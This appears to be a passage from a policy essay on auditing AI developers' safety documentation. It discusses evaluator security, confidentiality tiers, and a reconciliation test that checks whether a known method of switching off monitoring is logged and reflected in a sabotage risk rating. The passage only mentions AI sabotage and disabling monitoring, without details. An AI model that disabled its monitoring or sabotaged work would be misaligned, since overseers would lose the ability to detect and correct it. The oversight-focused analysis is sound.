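Giving more people access to security details creates another risk, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

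METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a small group within METR. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. The reconciliation test also requires access to fewer secrets than a full safety assessment. To check the entry on switching off monitoring, an auditor has to know that a method exists, that the log lists it and that the risk rating takes it into account, but not how the method works.

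A written list of gaps could help anyone who later sued the company, and lawyers may object to it for that reason. This risk is a good reason to run the test before the documents go out, because the company can then correct the sabotage rating on 11 June and never send California the wrong one. The company will find it very hard to claim good faith if it reads the auditor's list and files the old rating anyway.
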